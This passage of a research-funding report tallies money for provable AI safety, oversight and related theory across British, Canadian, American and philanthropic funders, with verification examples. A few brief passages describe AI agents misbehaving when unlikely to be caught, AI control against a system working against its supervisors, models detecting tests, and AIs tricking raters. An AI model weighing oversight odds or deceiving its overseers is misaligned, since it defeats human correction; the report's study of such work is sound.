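The theoretical areas overlap with oversight because theory can give an overseer ways to check an AI's work without redoing it. In a standard example from computer science, an untrusted AI claims that multiplying two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, gives a third matrix C. The overseer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so twenty independent checks miss an error less than once in a million.

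This is both scalable oversight, because a weak checker supervises a much stronger worker, and a mathematical guarantee. Goldwasser's description of the project fits her background, since she helped found the study of such exchanges between a powerful prover and a limited verifier. The difficulty in alignment is that "this plan is safe", unlike "C is the product of A and B", has no exact meaning, at least until someone writes a specification.

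Announcements from AISI, the recipients and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation that funds part of the programme, describe ten projects. The table sorts them by main promised result into provable safety, interpretability, oversight, "theory" and "other". "Theory" covers mathematical or statistical accounts of training, behaviour or incentives where no proved guarantee is promised. "Other" covers everything else, including test methods and datasets.

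Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes the projects on misalignment and on preferences. Brooks (2026) describes the four Canadian projects, those of Jin, Kong, Kahn and Jiang, in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

| Lead | Main result promised | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Provable safety |
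| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of how training produces misaligned AI | Theory |
| Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | An economic theory of rules and incentives for AI systems | Theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A training method with more predictable outcomes | Theory |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | A statistical account of when corrective training is trustworthy | Theory |
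| LawZero, Montreal | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Oversight |
| John Duchi, Stanford | The data needed for agents to reflect people's preferences | Other |
| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Physics data for testing how models learn | Other |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimates of very rare failures in language models | Other |
| Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues, Tübingen | Findings on whether models know they are being tested | Other |

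Several of these classifications are debatable. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, uses one component to propose hypotheses and another to check them. The checker is a trained model, and the two components communicate in natural language, so the checker's approval is evidence that a hypothesis is sound but falls well short of a proof. AISI calls this design a "prover-verifier style setup", which makes it sound like provable safety.

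Jiang's project has nearly the same aim as provable safety but a different method. She proposes using statistical tools built for rare events to estimate the probability of failures that ordinary testing would never find. An estimate of one failure in ten million could satisfy many users, but its accuracy would depend on how well the sampled situations match those in which the model is later used.

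Jin's guarantees depend on a different kind of assumption. For example, an AI agent might gain 1 point from undetected misbehaviour and lose 9 if caught. If an overseer checks a share p of its actions, misbehaving earns (1 − p) − 9p points on average, which is negative when p is above 10%. An agent that maximises its expected points will therefore provably behave if the overseer checks more than 10% of its actions. The proof does not cover an agent that misjudges its chance of being caught or does not care about points. Only experiments can show whether language models act enough like the agents of game theory for the proof to apply.

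Sorting the projects by the call's research areas would have been simpler, but it would have grouped Jin's project with Bergemann and Morris's. Both use game theory and economics, but only Jin promises a proof in the project description. Bergemann and Morris's project could also be classified as governance research, because it includes designing institutions around AI systems and is intended to help policymakers.

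One of the ten projects is meant to produce a provable guarantee, and five qualify if theory counts as well. Applied to the whole fund, these shares would give £2.7 million and £13.5 million. These estimates deserve little weight because AISI chose three of the projects to illustrate the range of its portfolio, four of the others are Canadian, and the ten include no interpretability work, which is surely an accident because AISI asked for it. Of these awards, only Jin's belongs in a strict count of core funding. The £13.5 million is a generous estimate for readers who think that any mathematical theory brings guarantees closer.

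### Canada

CIFAR committed $1 million, presumably in Canadian dollars, to its four projects. Each receives $165,000 for one year and may be renewed for a second. Funding all four costs $660,000 for one year or $1.32 million for two, so the commitment matches neither total. It would cover the first year for all four and a second year for two, with $10,000 left over. It might also include administration or the computing that projects receive on top of their grants.

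Jin's first-year award is worth roughly £90,000, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average and less than the £160,000 that ARIA's theory teams could expect for their first year. CIFAR is one of the Alignment Project's backers, so the £27 million probably already includes its million. The four awards are part of a Canadian programme of sixteen projects, most of which are unconnected to the Alignment Project.

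The Canadian AI Safety Institute shares its abbreviation, CAISI, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's centre for testing AI models. A search of budget documents for "CAISI" can return results for either one.

### The United States

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which had $20 million over 2023 and 2024. Of this, $15 million was public money and $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The total averaged $10 million a year, a little under half the yearly average for Safeguarded AI.

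A learning-enabled system contains a component trained on data, such as the software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. Researchers can prove some properties of small components directly. For example, one unit of a neural network might output 2a − b, or zero if that is negative. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output must lie between 0 and 2. A verifier can compute such ranges for each layer of the network in turn. The final range is certain to contain the true output, but the ranges tend to widen at every layer, and in a large network the final one may be too wide to rule anything out.

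Work of this kind is core provable safety, but the NSF programme also welcomed experimental evidence of safety, so the $20 million is an upper limit on its core funding. This money is also older than most of the funding described so far, including the British funding. University grants often run for several years, and some recipients may still be spending theirs, but adding the full sum to a 2026 total would overstate current American support.

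Formal Methods in the Field, the NSF's standing programme in this area, pairs verification specialists with researchers in other parts of computing. It aims to make software in general more dependable, so its grants fund a mix of work adjacent to provable AI safety and general formal-methods research.

DARPA has both core and adjacent programmes. AI Quantified is core because its purpose is to seek mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, although the military wants reliable performance as much as safety. PROVERS develops verification tools for ordinary software engineers, and expMath aims to build AI that helps mathematicians find and prove results. Both are adjacent because DARPA did not create them to make AI safe, though a better proof-writing AI would help every project that depends on machine-checked proofs.

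The Center for AI Standards and Innovation presents the same classification problem as AISI. It tests models and works on standards, so its budget would belong under government testing rather than oversight or governance research.

The $20 million total for the United States is a minimum, because it includes no amounts for DARPA, Formal Methods in the Field or the testing centre. Actual US funding for adjacent work is probably far higher, since DARPA has paid for verified software for well over a decade. ARIA's £59 million is therefore not evidence that Britain leads the field, because it covers Britain's best-documented programme while the US total covers only part of American funding.

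### What budget documents hide

Some of the British amounts are maximums, as are most of ARIA's. For example, if Systemic Safety grants averaged £150,000, the scheme cost £3 million rather than £4 million.

Award totals also exceed actual spending. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), provides for monthly payments in arrears, once recipients have reported on their milestones. Projects that fall behind receive their money later, and projects that fail may never receive all of it. Most of the £27 million that AISI had awarded by August 2026 was therefore unspent at that point, since the first grants dated only from February.

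AISI employs more than 100 technical staff. If each cost £150,000 a year with overheads, which is only a guess, they would account for about £15 million, a quarter of AISI's average annual budget of £60 million. Other employees would add to this, but a large part of the budget would remain for computing, grants and outside contracts. An estimate based on headcount would miss most of that spending. The published totals do not show how the money is divided.

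The £27 million also excludes the staff time that AISI contributes. Under AISI's guidance, a member of staff works with each shortlisted applicant for four weeks to improve the proposal, and recipients can get help from its researchers afterwards. If staff spent one day a week on each of the 101 shortlisted proposals, the total would be 404 days, or nearly two years of one person's working time, before any project began.

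The largest uncertainty comes from money that serves several purposes, and better accounts would only partly remove it. Even if AISI published the cost of every team, the accounts would show one salary for an employee who, in the same month, develops a test for deception in AI models (oversight research), runs it on a new release (testing) and briefs a minister on the result (policy advice). The table therefore does not divide such money, and marks a category only where the funder's purpose or a project description supports it.

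| Funding | Amount | Period | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Separate line for testing, research and advice |
| AISI, October 2026 Budget | £120 million | Not stated | The same separate line |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | One or two years in known cases | Split by project; a small part is core |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | Not stated | Other |
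| Systemic Safety grants | Up to £4 million | Not stated | Other, perhaps some governance |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research | £8.22 million | Initial round | Adjacent at most |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | 2023 and 2024 | Partly core |
| DARPA's AI Quantified | Not entered | – | Core |
| DARPA's PROVERS and expMath | Not entered | – | Adjacent |
| NSF Formal Methods in the Field | Not entered | – | Adjacent or general |

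Adding up the rows would give a misleading total, because AISI's grant schemes probably draw partly on the institute's own budget, OpenAI's £5.6 million is company money, and Open Philanthropy's $5 million will appear again in any list of its grants.

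## Philanthropic grants and the nonprofits they support

Private donors give far more to AI safety than ARIA does, but few of their published grants fund work on provable safety. Funders' grant lists show what they promised and to whom, and nonprofits' accounts show what the recipients spent. Both leave a lot out, and grant lists can differ widely in their totals for the same funder and year.

### A tally of grants for 2024

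Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, tallied the field's grants and updated the tally in January 2025. He selected the AI safety grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy and other funders and added them up by year. He counted research on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and left out work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Where a funder had not published a list for the year, he estimated the amount.

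| Funder | 2024 ($ million) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | Grant database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.2 | AI safety part of $19.86 million |
| US National Science Foundation | 10.0 | One year of a two-year programme |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | OpenAI's $10 million programme |
| Future of Life Institute | 5.0 | Estimate from announced programmes |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.0 | AI safety part of $5.4 million |
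| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | Fund set up by AI companies |
| Manifund | 1.5 | Crowdfunding platform |
| Other | 1.0 | – |
| **Total** | **111.2** | |

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 57% of the total. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Fixed-term programmes at the National Science Foundation and OpenAI gave another 18%. OpenAI's grants targeted interpretability, scalable oversight and related problems, so they probably funded few proofs.

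The table leaves out ARIA, the largest known funder of provable safety. ARIA's average of about $23 million a year would put it second, ahead of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, although it spent much less than that in 2024, when its programme was just starting.

Some entries overlap. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the National Science Foundation's money, or about $2.5 million for the year. It also provided about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, and the same share in 2024 would be $1.6 million. Counting both amounts twice would inflate the total by about 4%. The AI Safety Fund could add slightly to the double counting, because its backers include other funders of the field. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, alongside Anthropic, Google,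 Microsoft and OpenAI.

The likely undercount is much larger. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building organisations), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is 2.6 times McAleese's figure for the same funder and year, and using it in his table would raise the total to $215.6 million. The two figures cover different things, since Coefficient Giving can count grants it has not published and its categories may be wider than his. Even so, his tally is better read as a record of visible grants than as an estimate of all giving.

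Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* gives a third, even lower figure for that year, putting the funder's recorded technical grants at $28 million, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The entry is on a machine-compiled reference site, which is weak evidence by itself. If the figures are roughly right, about $19 million of the technical grants went to testing, which falls outside the four areas.

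A funder's wealth is an even less reliable guide to how much it gives. One of McAleese's readers had projected $189 million for 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, assuming the institute would spend a very large cryptocurrency donation over ten years. McAleese later put the institute's AI safety grants at $5 million. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists its total expenses for the year as $17.4 million, but a grant-maker's expenses also include staff and campaigns.

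### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Giving has grown so fast that the 2024 total is now largely out of date. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or give grants, has rough figures for ten other funders, eight of which appear below.

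| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Over 1,000 | Its own forecast of commitments |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from a plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Planned giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 20–40 | Planned giving |
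| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Estimate for a new fund |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | Planned tenfold increase |

The columns add up to about $490 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. The bulletin has only one rough figure for each of the other two funds: $10 million for AISTOF, which pools donors' money for urgent projects, and $3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. Its 2025 total for Coefficient Giving is higher, at $400 million, based on grants that two of Coefficient Giving's funds list publicly. Coefficient Giving does not mention governance in describing the $351 million, so that sum may leave out some policy grants.

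These totals include work other than research, such as training programmes, campaigns and forecasting. The same gift can also appear in two rows, since organisations such as Longview mainly advise wealthy donors on where to give. Still, the growth is too large for double counting to explain. ARIA's average of $23 million a year equals nearly 5% of the 2025 total but only 1.3% of the 2026 total. Unless the new donors also fund provable safety, its share of the field's money will fall quickly, even if its funding holds steady.

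### Sorting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is a good test of how well grants can be sorted by area, because its list is complete. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the recipients and amounts of 88 grants, which add up to the full $34.33 million.

All 88 grants are for "general support" of an organisation, a team or one person's research, so they can't be sorted by stated purpose. Each grant instead counts in full toward the area in which its recipient does most of its work, or stays unassigned if no single area accounts for most of that work. Policy research bodies count as governance research, but groups that mainly campaign for legislation do not. As with the Alignment Project, "theory" means mathematical work without the promise of a proved guarantee.

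*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that $29.4 million of the 2025 SFF round went to AI. This is the midpoint between $28.2 million, which counts only the organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, which also includes the full grant of every organisation that did some AI work. Most of the rest went to biosecurity, and small sums went to causes such as longevity and fertility.

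| Area | Recipients counted | $ million | Share of AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable safety | Topos Institute, CORAL | 0.36 | 1.2% |
| Theory | AFFINE (two grants), Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor | 1.53 | 5.2% |
| Interpretability | Timaeus | 0.28 | 0.9% |
| Scalable oversight | None | 0 | 0% |
| Governance research | RAND's technology policy centre, GovAI, Oxford China Policy Lab, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, eight smaller grants | 5.48 | 18.6% |
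| Unassigned | All others | 21.8 | 74% |

Even the first row counts provable safety generously. It includes CORAL, which received $140,000 and works on a mathematical theory of learning agents that could support proofs about how they behave. It also includes the Topos Institute, which received $220,000 and develops mathematics for describing complex systems. A stricter reader would call that work related to provable safety but not part of it. On the strict reading, provable safety received 0.5% of the AI money. A generous count that includes theory, like the one for the Alignment Project, gives 6.4%.

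Nearly three quarters of the money went to recipients that do not fit clearly into one research area. These include organisations that work in several areas, such as FAR.AI, as well as training programmes and the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts. The total for scalable oversight is zero because no recipient clearly specialises in it, but several of the unassigned groups probably do some work on it.

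Governance's share of the AI money depends heavily on whether campaigning counts as research. The AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, which mostly try to influence legislation, together received $3.3 million. Counting them would raise the share from 19% to 30%.

### A few very large grants

Errors in classifying the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants matter less than a single decision about how to classify Coefficient Giving's. When McAleese examined Open Philanthropy's database, its average AI safety grant was $1.67 million but its median was only about $257,000, so a few large grants make up most of the money. The concentration has since increased, because most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

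Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will scale up "rigorous alignment research". That is twice the £59 million budget of ARIA's programme. If half of the grant funded work on formal guarantees, that half would match the ARIA programme's budget.

The published description does not commit the team to producing proofs. Irving helped devise debate, a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges between them. Researchers can sometimes prove that such a method works if the systems and the judge meet certain assumptions, so a team studying it rigorously may well produce theorems. Most of the grant probably counts as funding for oversight and theory, but nobody outside the organisation can yet say in what proportions. Under a strict rule, none of it counts as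 core funding for provable safety.

Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after the first conversation. This is the closest of its large grants to provable safety, because mathematicians write proofs. However, the grant does not limit them to that subject, and they could equally study how training works or how AI agents bargain with each other.

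The other two grants that Coefficient Giving describes in detail are easier to classify. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It is known for AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if the system is working against its supervisors. These methods rely on monitoring and on weaker, trusted models, so they fall under a broad definition of scalable oversight. Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three years for data and benchmarks that track AI progress. Policymakers use that information, but collecting it is not governance research as defined here.

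These four grants total at least $308 million, and none is explicitly for provable safety. Resolution and Tsimerman's institute account for $170 million, or 55%. Depending on how they spend it, philanthropic funding for provable safety in 2026 could range from almost nothing to more than all of ARIA's. The top of that range is very unlikely, because both organisations would have to spend everything on formal guarantees.

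Smaller funders gave too little to make much difference. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, made 27 AI safety grants in 2025 totaling $10 million, or about $370,000 each. Manifund made 234 grants totaling $6 million, or about $26,000 each. With the Long-Term Future Fund's $3 million, the total is $19 million. Even if all three had funded only proofs, they would have given less than ARIA's yearly average.

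Small grants can also be hard to classify. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* is a proposal to prove facts about how a developer trained an AI model. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to prove how much computing a training run used without disclosing the model, and governments could then check compliance with an agreement that limits computing. The method gives a mathematical guarantee about the model's training, but not about its behaviour. If grants are classified by their purpose, the project is governance research.

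### Formal guarantees in the 2025 technical call

A call for proposals shows what a funder wants to support more directly than a list of its grants does. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas, none of them named for formal guarantees, formal verification or proof.

Seven of the 21 areas form a group on model transparency, which is mostly interpretability. At least two more concern oversight. One covers tests of systems for constraining and monitoring AI, with a particular interest in methods such as debate, and the other covers AI systems that trick the people who rate them. A separate call covered governance.

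Open Philanthropy's nearest match to provable safety is a pair of research areas called "Trust from first principles". It compared their aim to the way people trust nuclear power plants and rockets, which rests more on tested theories than on trial and error. One area is the theoretical study of why trained models generalise as they do. The other, which it marked as a favourite, is estimating how often a model will behave very badly in situations too rare for ordinary tests to find.

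If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million uses, a developer who tries a million random inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Even 30 million trials without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than one in 10 million. The call therefore asked for methods that use the model's internal structure to estimate the rate without waiting for a failure. These methods would produce an estimate rather than a proof, as in Bei Jiang's project for the Alignment Project.

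Open Philanthropy's list of research areas omitted formal methods, but not necessarily because it had considered and rejected them. It said the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well, and that it expected to fund some work outside the list. It also invited entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, though it set a high bar for them. A good proposal for provable safety could have won a grant, but applicants would have had to persuade evaluators who had not requested such work.

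A keyword search would give a different answer. The call describes an exercise in which one team tries to make an AI system follow "some specification of its safety behavior" while another looks for inputs that make the system violate it. "Specification" is a central term in formal methods, but here it means a standard that people test against. FAR.AI's plan to develop "formal safety cases" could also mislead a keyword search, because a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe and may rest entirely on test results.

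### What the nonprofits spend

Nonprofits' annual accounts avoid some of these difficulties. Their expense figures count money once, at the organisation that uses it, and include spending funded by general support and private gifts as well as by published grants.

| Organisation | Main work | $ million a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Governance research and training | 11.9 | Expenses in 2025 |
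| FAR.AI | Technical safety, governance, events | 9.6 | One three-year grant, averaged |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Provable safety | 0.67 | Expenses in 2024 |
| Atlas Computing | Provable safety | 0.42 | Estimated annual budget |

The figures for the two provable safety groups are small. Atlas Computing, founded by Evan Miyazono, builds AI tools that help people write formal specifications, according to the website of the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit (2025), which he helped organise. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing*, the group's public ledger, shows $2.07 million raised and $1.90 million paid out in total. The balance of $167,000 would cover less than five months of the group's estimated budget.

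The Beneficial AI Foundation, which sponsored the same summit, spent $644,009 in 2023 and $670,550 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Beneficial Ai Foundation*, a summary of its tax filings. In 2024 it gave away $360,000 in two grants, so it spent at most about $310,000 on its own work. It took in only $125,000 that year and ended it with assets of $721,000, about 13 months' spending. The foundation went on to verify the cryptographic library behind Signal, so it has presumably raised more money since and may now spend much more than it did in 2024.

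Together the two groups spend about $1.1 million a year. GovAI spends eleven times as much, but not all of it on research. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI had 40 full-time staff at the end of the year, 17 of them on its research team, and also ran fellowships for people starting careers in AI policy. If costs are proportional to staff, research took about $5 million. GovAI's total expenses also included the one-off cost of fitting out a London office. They almost doubled from 2024 to 2025, so a comparison using 2024 figures would have shown a gap about half as wide.

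The evidence for FAR.AI's place in the table is weaker. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five principal supporters, but about 95% of the headline sum came from one of them, Coefficient Giving, whose record of a three-year, $28.675 million grant is reproduced in Longterm Wiki (2026). The grant averages $9.6 million a year, though FAR.AI will probably spend less at first and more later, since it plans to expand its research staff from 15 to over 30.

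The table omits METR and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI systems, for lack of comparable yearly figures. METR received $548,000 in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, but that is only part of its income, so comparing it with GovAI's full expenses would be misleading.

Counting LawZero as provable safety would change the comparison most. It reportedly launched in 2025 with about $30 million in gifts, many times what the two smaller nonprofits spend in a year. However, that is a launch total rather than annual spending, and most of LawZero's budget belongs under oversight, as does its Alignment Project award.

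Comparing only nonprofits also understates the total funding for provable safety. Governance research depends heavily on nonprofits like GovAI, whereas ARIA funds provable safety directly, much of it in universities and companies. ARIA's average of $23 million a year is almost twice GovAI's total spending. The nonprofits' accounts show that provable safety receives very little philanthropic funding. If ARIA's programme ends in 2027 without a successor, the existing charities would need many times their present income to replace it.

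### New donors in 2026

Several new sources could provide that income, but most of the large sums involved are only planned. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, intends to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. By mid-2026 it had announced $130 million in grants, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for AI safety is a guess about how the foundation will divide the rest. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so the part relevant to the four areas may be much smaller.

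Longview's expected $350 million is an extrapolation too. The total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, an increase of $177 million, and the bulletin doubled that to cover the full year. One or two very large gifts in the first half would make the doubled figure too high.

Donations by staff at AI companies are the hardest to measure. Employees of companies such as Anthropic hold shares that have risen greatly in value, and many people in the field expect some of them to donate a lot of this wealth. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a wave of new donors but writes that the amount and timing of their donations are unclear. It is encouraging organisations to expand now, partly so that they are ready for that money.

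There appears to be no public total for what AI company staff have given to AI safety, let alone to provable safety. The only firm figure is indirect. In 2025, Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna), more than double the year before. That amount covers all causes, including global health and farm animal welfare, and does not show how much came from people who work in AI.

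Even an established funder's announced total can include money that recipients have not yet received. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its 2025 round, it had paid out only $6.15 million of the $34.33 million, or 18%. Most of the remainder was awaiting payment. Another $9.7 million depended on recipients raising matching donations from other people, and those that fail to do so will get much less than the announced amount. This condition applied to $696,000 of GovAI's $756,000 grant and $719,000 of FAR.AI's $919,000.

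The 2026 round has a similar delay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10–20 million for its main track, with smaller budgets for two specialised ones, and expected to announce the main results in September. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the same method to choose grants, plans to publish its first recommendations on 23 October. Its initial backers include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so much of its $20 million may come from the field's existing donors rather than new ones.

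### What grant records leave out

General support is the main reason grants are hard to sort by research area. Donors have good reasons to give it, since an organisation that can move money between projects can respond to new results without asking permission. But the funder's records then don't show which research the money paid for. A grant to FAR.AI may pay for interpretability in one month and a governance workshop in the next, and only FAR.AI's internal budget could show how much went to each.

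Some gifts are private. Atlas Computing publishes nearly every payment it receives, but its two largest contributors appear to be accounts at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which together gave $1.165 million. Another $170,000 came through Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity, claims the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. About 65% of the money Atlas Computing has raised therefore came through intermediaries that do not have to name the donor. Its most visible grants are $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences and $250,000 from Protocol Labs, a technology company. A search of funders' lists would probably find only the Schmidt Sciences grant.

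Donor-advised funds also make it harder to date a gift. An employee may truthfully report donating $10 million to charity while all of the money is still in the fund and no research group has received any. A surge in giving by AI company staff could therefore appear in donors' statements a year or more before it appears in research nonprofits' accounts.

Large funders also keep some grants private. The bulletin's figure of $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025 includes only public grants, and its compiler could not find a total for the others. As far as anyone can tell, provable safety is no more likely than other areas to receive private grants, so leaving them out affects the totals more than each area's share. The exception would be a single large private grant to provable safety, which would change its share because the field is so small.

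Published figures can also be out of date. The Long-Term Future Fund has not reported its payouts for a long time, so the figure of $3 million is little more than a guess. The latest expenses for the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Future of Life Institute are from 2024, before giving to AI safety grew so quickly. Tables that compare such figures with Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026 make organisations that report late look smaller than they are.

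A record may also name a host organisation instead of the research group. CORAL's $140,000 goes to Ashgro, a nonprofit that receives money for projects without a legal organisation of their own, and Rethink Priorities receives the grant for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An analyst working from tax filings would see the host and could miss the project. Combining the filings with grant lists might lead the analyst to count both.

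Some funders give to other funders, so money can pass through several organisations before it reaches a research group. Tallinn donates to the AI Safety Fund, which supports FAR.AI, so his money can reach FAR.AI through that fund as well as through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences makes its own AI safety grants, helped to pay for the AI Safety Fund and, according to the AI Security Institute, backs the British government's Alignment Project. Its money can therefore appear under philanthropy, an industry fund or a government programme.

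Grant databases miss two other kinds of spending almost entirely. AI companies pay for safety research from their own budgets, which McAleese estimated separately, using staff numbers. Universities also support researchers through salaries and studentships that no AI safety funder records. McAleese estimated this support at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on how much ordinary academic research counted as AI safety, and settled on about $1 million. Formal methods is an established academic subject, so provable safety may draw more on this unrecorded support than newer areas do, but grant records cannot show how much.

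## Funds for AI in mathematics and private investment in formal verification

Some of the largest supporters of machine-checked proof have little to do with AI safety. A trading firm pays for AI that helps mathematicians, charities and a cloud company support the proof assistant Lean, and venture capitalists back companies that build AI theorem provers. Provable safety researchers could use much of what they fund, but almost none of this money counts as core funding.

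### The AI for Math Fund

XTX Markets, a trading firm founded by Alex Gerko, put $9.2 million into the new AI for Math Fund in December 2024. Renaissance Philanthropy, the nonprofit that helps administer OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, runs the fund. According to Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), the ultimate goal was a digital assistant for mathematicians, like those programmers already had.

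Terence Tao, a mathematician who advises the fund, wrote that it had doubled its awards because so many of the proposals were good. In September 2025 it gave $18 million to 29 projects, an average of about $620,000 each. In March 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets committed another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million (Renaissance Philanthropy, 2026).

The press release for that increase is dated March 5, 2025, but the year must be a typo for 2026, because the release describes the first 29 projects as already chosen and gives March 30, 2026 as the deadline for new applications. Using the printed date would make the fund appear to have shrunk from $31.5 million to $18 million within six months.

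Each new total includes the previous one, so adding the three headline figures gives $58.7 million, nearly twice the real commitment. University announcements make this mistake easier because they tend to quote the fund's total when reporting one award. The University of Cambridge, for example, gives the total as $18 million (£13.2 million).

Of the $13.5 million added in 2026, $10.5 million is for a second round of grants, worth $100,000 to $1 million each. At the first round's average grant size, the $10.5 million would pay for about 17 projects. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* gives August 2026 as the decision date, but the nonprofit does not appear to have published the winners. The other $3 million is for very small grants and fieldbuilding.

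Most grants last one or two years. If the first projects started in September 2025 and the last finish in August 2028, the $31.5 million averages $10.5 million a year, a little under half of ARIA's yearly average for Safeguarded AI.

### Sorting the projects

Software for proving theorems in mathematics can also help verify programs, because a proof assistant treats a claim about a program as a statement to prove, just like a theorem. Suppose a program reverses a list of n items by moving the item at position i to position n − 1 − i. To show that it never writes outside the list, someone has to prove that if i lies between 0 and n − 1, then so does n − 1 − i. The proof assistant Lean has a command, "grind", that proves such inequalities automatically and works equally well in number theory.

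A fund for AI in mathematics can make proving easier but still leave much of the work of verifying software undone, because software proofs have requirements that mathematical proofs don't. A proof about a Rust program, for example, needs a precise account of what each Rust instruction does, which is why Microsoft's SymCrypt project relied on a special translation tool.

The fund invited work on software. In *AI for Math Fund announcement*, Constantin (2024) encouraged applications that used AI with proof assistants "or other formal verification tools", and the first round's categories included AI that writes verifiable code. Few of the winners seem to have proposed such work. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* lists 28 titles for the 29 awards, without amounts. The table sorts the awards mostly by title, so some classifications are guesses.

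| Main use | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | 1 | Language models that reason about reactive programs |
| Shared proof tools | 12 | "Copilots for Isabelle", "GNN-SMT", "LeanAide" |
| Mathematics | 11 | "Mathbench", "LeanTutor", "Domain Specific Documentation for Mathlib" |
| Unclear from the title | 4 | "Sketchpad", "Vellum" |

A reactive program, such as a lift controller, keeps running and responding to events, so the first project is close to what provable safety needs. The shared tools vary more in their relevance. Researchers used the Isabelle proof assistant to verify the seL4 operating-system core, so a better tool for writing Isabelle proofs would have obvious uses in security.

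According to UCLA, a project by Raghu Meka of UCLA and Pravesh Kothari of Princeton will develop a method for finding "resolution proofs" for Boolean satisfiability problems, in which a computer looks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. This part of the work is easy to miss because the project's title names Sidorenko's conjecture, an open problem about graphs, and suggests pure mathematics.

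Chip designers use the same technique. They write a formula that is true exactly when the chip produces a wrong output, and if no values make it true, the chip has no such error. A resolution proof shows that no such values exist by combining statements two at a time until they reach a contradiction. For example, "A or B" and "not A or C" together imply "B or C". A simple program can check every step. The project therefore counts as a shared proof tool.

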